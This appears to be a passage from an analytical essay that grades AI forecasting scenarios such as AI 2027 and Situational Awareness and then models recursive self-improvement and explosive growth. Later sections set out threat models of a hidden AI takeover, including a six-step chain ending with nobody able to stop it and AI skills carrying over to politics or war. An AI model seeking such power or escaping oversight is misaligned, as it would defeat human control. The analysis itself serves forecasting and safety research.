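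The scenario moves faster than its authors expected. Lifland's median date for an AI that could replace a company's best programmers was 2030, more than five years after publication, while in the story it takes about two years. Someone who held Lifland's view and expected steady progress would have predicted less than 40% of the scenario's pace, so on these measures reality has been closer to the scenario than to Lifland's forecast. Lifland might also have expected a fast start followed by a slowdown, which these grades can't yet rule out. Kokotajlo moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 at the start of this year to mid-2028 by April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

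### Situational Awareness

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*. Of the three scenarios, it is the closest to a growth model. He assumed that the computing power used for training would grow by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold, and that better algorithms would contribute the same amount, so effective compute would grow tenfold a year. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", such as letting a model reason step by step or use tools. By 2027 the combined gains would equal another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he found it "strikingly plausible" that AI could then do the work of an AI researcher.

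Aschenbrenner's tenfold figure was very accurate. Epoch AI's measurements, which also revealed the error in Cotra's model, came to 10.7-fold. But he was continuing a trend already visible in 2024, so his forecast was the same as the simple baseline.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) graded the essay almost two years after it appeared and found that most of its forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or had some support. The best models at the time of the essay scored about 60% on a hard test of graduate-level science, and Aschenbrenner expected models to master it within a generation or two. By May 2026 the best score was 94%. He expected large gains from letting models think for longer, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model within months. He also argued that electricity would limit the growth of American AI more than chips would, and that companies would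 turn to natural gas despite their climate pledges. Manufacturers of large gas turbines have since sold out through 2027.

His forecasts about size were less consistently accurate. A year after publication, the biggest cloud companies were spending about $320 billion a year, slightly more than the $300 billion his curve implied. But the largest known training clusters had only 100,000 to 150,000 top-end chips, compared with the roughly 300,000 it implied. He also assumed revenue would keep doubling every six months, and so forecast that a single company would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. OpenAI and Anthropic only reached that combined, so the larger of them was at most one doubling short.

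He also expected open models to fade as American companies kept their best methods secret. That was wrong, since the best open models are now Chinese and only months behind. AI 2027 got this right a year later, when the evidence was much clearer.

His political forecasts have mostly failed so far. He expected the US government to take over the leading AI companies by 2027 or 2028 in a project like the Manhattan Project, backed by trillions of dollars from Congress and by a coalition of democracies. An executive order of November 2025 invoked the Manhattan Project, but the companies remain separate, Congress has not provided the money, and the government has loosened export controls on chips instead of tightening them. The takeover could still happen by 2028.

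Dubach thinks a reader of industry newsletters and chipmakers' presentations could have made most of the successful forecasts, and that Aschenbrenner's contribution was to commit to a dated story in which the trends build on one another. That seems fair, since even the idea of letting models think for longer was in Kokotajlo's essay three years earlier. But it means the accuracy of Aschenbrenner's essay is mostly evidence for the trends.

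### How much credit the story deserves

All three scenarios were more accurate about technology than about politics and society, as was the 1967 list by Kahn and Wiener, which was most accurate about computers. Technology has trends that forecasters can build on. Kokotajlo has described the trends behind his 2021 essay as its "skeleton" and the story as flesh on the bones. If so, a forecaster could have made many of the essay's numerical predictions without writing a story.

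The qualitative predictions are different, because no one could have extrapolated from the trends of 2021 that safety researchers would spend 2025 tempting AIs to misbehave and then arguing about the results, as Kokotajlo correctly predicted. He foresaw this by thinking about causes, although a plain list could have contained the same predictions. He answers that writing the story makes him notice questions he would otherwise have missed. For example, he says he thought about what chatbots would come to say about their own feelings only when he reached that point in the story. He regards scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasting and encourages everyone to do both.

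There is also the problem of the scenarios nobody remembers. Kokotajlo wrote his for an online event that he organized with Katja Grace, and the announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (2021), invited people to write and criticize histories of the future. One reader replied with a scenario in which AI-made ideologies ruin research institutions, people forget how to make good chips, and technology stagnates for many years. It has no dates, so nobody can grade it properly, but it looks nothing like the world of 2026. Suppose that twenty people write scenarios and each has a 5% chance of looking this accurate by luck. The chance that at least one of them will is

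1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Kokotajlo anticipated part of this when he challenged anyone who called his story inaccurate to produce one from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. But we would need the whole set of such stories to tell how unusual his accuracy is. AI 2027 is better evidence in this respect, because it was famous before anyone could check it. Its technology predictions have been decent so far, though progress has been slower than predicted, and this assessment comes mostly from its own authors.

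The parts that people can grade also come before the sharp break that each author expected. A reader of Second Thoughts complained that AI 2027 is two stories, one in which progress continues fairly normally until early 2027 and one in which AI suddenly takes over most office work, and that being right about the first doesn't imply being right about the second. The published part of the 2021 essay also stops before the break. Kokotajlo later commented that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over that year, and he suspected that many readers who found the published part plausible had not realized where it was heading. Lifland, replying to Second Thoughts, expected plenty of evidence about the second story before the break, such as measurements of uplift, but worried that people would not change their minds because none of it would be obvious.

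## What the evidence implies for AI takeoff

The discontinuity in scenarios like AI 2027 would begin when AI takes over AI research. Better AI has the same effect as adding researchers, but the remaining discoveries get harder to make. Whether progress speeds up or slows depends on which effect is stronger. Growth modellers express this balance as a single number, and much of the debate about takeoff is about how far to trust that number.

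### Software that improves itself

We count an AI's software as twice as good when it does the same work with half the computing power. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of the total research ever done on it. Total research must then grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for software quality to double once, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.

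Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers, who work through the research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 0.8, each one takes 19% longer. If r is 1.2, each takes 11% less time. With a first doubling of six months, the totals are:

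| Improvement in software | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4-fold | 13 months | 11 months |
| 32-fold | 44 months | 24 months |
| 1,000-fold | 12 years | 3.1 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 82 years | 4.1 years |
| Infinite | Never | About 55 months |

The right-hand column shows hyperbolic growth, so something must stop it before it reaches infinity. But a millionfold improvement in four years would be a very fast takeoff even if growth stopped there. At the end of the first year, an observer could hardly tell the two columns apart.

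In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) rely on estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which favors acceleration, but the 90% intervals for two of the three areas extend below 1, in one case to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which is a crude proxy. Computing power also grew very quickly during the period they studied, and if it caused some of the progress, r is lower than estimated. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so r could be higher.

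Using the averages of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast as today about 17 months after full automation. But those averages imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume it makes progress less than twice as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If we assume exactly twice as fast and keep the same r (about 1.4), reaching the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months. That is still quick, so the conclusion depends much more on whether r is above 1 than on how much adding researchers speeds up progress.

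### Chips and waiting time

AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and other work that did not go directly into a public product. How much faster would research go if AI supplied far more researchers but no more chips?

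Economists often describe such cases with the formula

research output = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where C is computing power for experiments, L is research labor and both start at 1. The number ρ determines how well one can replace the other, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(CL). Holding computing power fixed gives:

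| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the output | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 270 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, no number of AI researchers could more than double the output. So whether software alone could drive an explosion depends on this elasticity as well as on r, and nobody knows the elasticity. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from AI companies' spending, but Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive.

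The answer may depend on how large experiments have to be. Researchers can already predict some properties of a large model from very small ones, and a large AI workforce might find better ways to do this. But according to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this problem by themselves, because they would reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the final training run by the same proportion.

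People and machines are also limited in how much research they can do at the same time. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day and that a day of research takes about half a million. If AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI would have the equivalent of about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten. But as the economist Phil Trammell points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps must wait for others.

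Standard growth models ignore this limit. In Trammell's version, an explosion still happens on schedule if methods for dividing up research improve as quickly as the AI workforce grows. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. AI researchers have some advantages, since a new copy starts out knowing everything the others know. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suspects that one Einstein alongside one Bohr could have developed quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred copies of Einstein.

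*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) focuses on how long each AI takes to help build its successor. The equation behind the r table assumes that every small improvement immediately speeds up the next one, but training a leading model can take three months or more. If a generation can never take less than some minimum time, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date, so progress can't become infinite by then, however large the gains. Growth can still accelerate if each generation brings a bigger proportional improvement than the last. Ord thinks a plausible path is that automation shortens generations to a minimum, after which progress continues at a fast but steady rate and eventually levels off. AI could still make several years' progress in one year on this path.

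### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues released in December 2025, combines many of these effects. It estimates when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding by extending METR's time-horizon trend and adjusting for computing power and AI's help with research. It then follows research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until AI matches the best human researcher and people are no longer needed. Better coding matters less and less because the company runs short of chips for experiments. The model's fastest takeoffs usually happen when taste improves more quickly than good ideas run out.

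With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model doesn't cover the automation of chipmaking or of the wider economy.

The model's first forecasts put automated coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. Most of the difference came from changing how the model treats AI's speedup of research, and less came from new data. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines. The percentages are best read as the team's judgements, made consistent by a model. They lack the support that thousands of back-tests give a forecast of solar prices.

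### From the laboratory to the economy

Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model also included AI research, developed a broader theory with three economists in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In this theory, research in one industry helps research in others, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

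Automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to cause explosive growth, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Chip research matters most, because its returns have diminished much more slowly than those in other areas. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years.

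Past steady growth is weak evidence against explosive growth from AI, even though people have already automated much more than 13% of what their ancestors did and growth in rich countries has stayed steady. Part of the reason is that the 13% refers to today's tasks, and AI can do them in whatever quantity the economy can pay for. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which Ege Erdil co-wrote, argues that standard models of growth through research explain recent steady growth fairly well, since investment can't produce more people. The same models predict explosive growth once AI can replace workers well enough, because an economy can invest its output in more AI.

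A stronger objection comes from the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who argue that the tasks people still have to do will hold everything else back. The 13% figure depends on assuming that they won't. In the formula behind it, doing a million times as much of 13% of the tasks raises output by a factor of

1,000,000^0.13 ≈ 6.

If every product instead needs a fixed amount of every task, making 13% of tasks free only lets people move their time to the other 87%, and output rises by about 15% (1/0.87 ≈ 1.15). The difference between a sixfold gain and a 15% gain comes entirely from an assumption about how well tasks can replace one another.

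Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, but show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. This reply is valid, but the forecast then depends on the speed of future automation, for which Chan and colleagues found no good data. Davidson and colleagues add that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to explode.

What AI automates also matters. Trammell and Korinek reviewed this literature and concluded that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise growth. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough on its own. A software explosion inside an AI company could therefore happen without explosive economic growth, at least for a while.

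### A takeoff that output would not show

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, which means growth of about 19% a year before growth of 100%. Even explosive growth can pass this test. If output follows a simple hyperbola, each doubling takes half the remaining time, so a four-year doubling starts eight years before output becomes infinite and a one-year doubling starts two years before. That leaves two years between the end of the first and the start of the second, so a "slow" takeoff would come with an economic warning, but possibly a short one.

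Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that GDP was the wrong thing to watch. He thought the last moment at which people can still change the outcome matters most, and that it could come before growth speeds up at all. In AI 2027, for example, a fictional company uses its best AI mainly to do research, and the decisive change takes place in its data centers while most of the economy carries on much as before.

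A rough calculation shows how little of this might appear in the statistics. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached an annual revenue of about $100 billion in July, while the world produces more than $100 trillion a year. Their revenue could grow tenfold and still be only about 1% of world output. (Revenue doesn't measure all of AI's effects, but most of the others would take longer to appear.)

Cunningham and colleagues explain how the scenario could happen. Computers can check answers in algorithms, mathematics and much of programming, so AI can practise on these problems by trial and error. It might become extremely good at improving algorithms while staying mediocre at work that is harder to check. Progress in AI research could then accelerate with little effect on the economy. But this also makes the scenario less alarming, because an AI that is superhuman only at checkable tasks may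 not be able to outmaneuver governments. For AI to take over without first noticeably raising economic output, the skills that win power would have to improve along with the skills that speed up research, while the skills that earn money lag behind or go unused.

Competition makes that harder. A company that keeps its best AI to itself gives up revenue, and AI 2027 recently put the leading company's advantage over its rivals at no more than two months. But if progress became ten times as fast, a two-month lead would equal 20 months of progress at today's pace, so a small lead could become a large one before anyone outside the company noticed.

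Other measures of takeoff are also hard to interpret. Ord notes that if METR's time horizon rose to infinity, which might look like an explosion, it would only mean that AI had become perfectly reliable at the sort of computer work METR tests. That AI could still be poor at learning new things. Progress can also look exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another, so a forecaster can't identify a takeoff from the shape of a single graph.

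### Old mistakes in new forecasts

Both sides rely on a kind of extrapolation that has failed before. People who expect the economy to keep growing at about 3% a year assume the trend will continue even though its cause may change. A forecaster in 1909 who extrapolated from ocean liners would have missed the airplane in the same way. Forecasters who use r also extrapolate. They estimate it from a period when people did the research and computing power was growing fast, then apply it to millions of AIs sharing a fixed number of chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested these equations only on growth of a few percent a year. Kremer's population model also fit the past well, until people stopped responding to higher incomes by having more children.

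The software models share the weakness of Biological Anchors, where one badly estimated input caused most of the error. Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the time for a thousandfold improvement from twelve years to three, and both values fall within two of Ho and Whitfill's three ranges. Reporting a single date from such a model repeats Cotra's mistake of understating uncertainty. The results of the economic models depend just as heavily on how easily one task can replace another.

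A sudden takeover requires a longer chain of events. AI has to automate research, r has to stay above 1, chips must not hold progress back, one company has to get well ahead, its AI's skills have to carry over to politics or war, and nobody must be able to stop it in time. If each of these six steps had, for example, an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole chain would have a 26% chance, although a sudden takeover could also happen in other ways. An economic explosion without a takeover needs fewer steps, and a few years of unusually fast progress in AI needs fewer still.

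The historical arguments for and against explosive growth both rely on very few cases. Hanson's forecast of a new growth mode depends on at most three earlier jumps. The claim that automation never speeds up growth in rich countries depends on about as many cases, such as steam, electricity and computers, and none of these technologies could do most of the research. These cases can justify a starting guess that explosive growth is unlikely in any particular decade, but they shouldn't outweigh direct measurements of how AI is affecting research.

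### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The measurements from late 2026 are inconsistent. The strongest evidence of a speed-up is METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. Chan and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that AI did 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% in March. If that work stopped taking up people's time, the staff could do about 35% more. Doubling the pace of progress would require AI to speed up much of the remaining work or find better ideas.

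In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the company's own progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capabilities index had been rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

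A few weeks later, by contrast, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in improving its successors was a significant factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the improvement process ran by itself.

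The two accounts can both be true, because AI may do a lot of useful work while the remaining problems get harder, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Four releases in five weeks show how quickly a company can finish and ship related models, not how quickly their abilities improve. The October finding deserves more weight because the company compared its progress with a trend, while an executive describing recent successes makes no such comparison. But the finding only covers the period up to Argon, and the pace could have changed since then.

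Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to judge how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They estimate that it would do so if every one-point gain on Epoch's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%, and they think it has been rising. The loop therefore has about 60% of the strength it needs. In the simplest version of such a loop, with people and chips growing steadily, progress would eventually settle at

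1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

times the pace it would have without the loop. This is the arithmetic behind Yudkowsky's comparison of AI to a nuclear reactor. It means that METR's twofold speed-up could be the start of an explosion, but also fits a loop that makes progress faster once and then stops adding to it. If the gain rose from 9% to 12%, the multiplier would be 5, and at 14% it would be 15. Small improvements matter a great deal near the threshold. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it could easily be off by enough to change the conclusion.

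The kinds of problems AI is solving may also matter. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR compare AI to an apple-picking robot in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), because many researchers think it is only taking the low-hanging fruit. If so, a lab that starts using AI agents could make a burst of easy improvements and then slow down again. A year of fast progress would look the same whether or not a slowdown followed.

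The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved towards shorter timelines in November, expecting AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Computers can check the answers in that field, so this progress is better evidence for an acceleration in algorithms than for one elsewhere. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil had made the case for explosive growth in earlier work, so the disagreement with Patel is largely about timing. A 20% chance within about two years is still far higher than the historical rate of sharp breaks would suggest.

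### Observations that would separate the views

The most useful evidence would come from a lab whose progress kept accelerating while its computing power stayed the same. That would show directly that better software was producing still better software. If AI did nearly all of a lab's research for a year and progress was no faster than the growth in its computing power, a software explosion would look much less likely.

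Labs rarely stop buying chips, so forecasters may need experiments to find out what would limit AI researchers. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. The point at which extra agents stop helping would show the limit on parallel work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that limit rises. Researchers could also check whether discoveries from small experiments still work in the largest models, which would help show whether a shortage of chips will hold AI researchers back.

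AI companies already have other important figures, such as how much computing power they use to run AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this, and without it nobody can estimate the return on research properly. They also want to know what share of technical advances AI produces. Ord wants companies to report how long each generation of models takes. If that time kept shrinking, acceleration could continue, while a firm minimum would suggest that progress will settle at a faster but steady rate.

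Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months, according to the estimate Chan and colleagues use. If full automation began at that pace, the next five doublings would take about 18 months with an r of 1.2 and 33 months with an r of 0.8. The first two would take 8.5 months with the higher r and just under 10 with the lower, a difference too small to measure reliably. The clearest test of r would therefore come only after AI had improved a great deal.

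Economic output could still distinguish Christiano's view from the scenarios of a hidden takeoff. If AI companies' revenue and the wider economy's growth rate rise along with AI's research ability, there is less reason to expect a sudden change that doesn't show up in economic statistics. A widening gap between what a company's internal AI can do and what its customers can buy would be worrying. National accounts would not reveal this gap, so outsiders would have to test the internal models.
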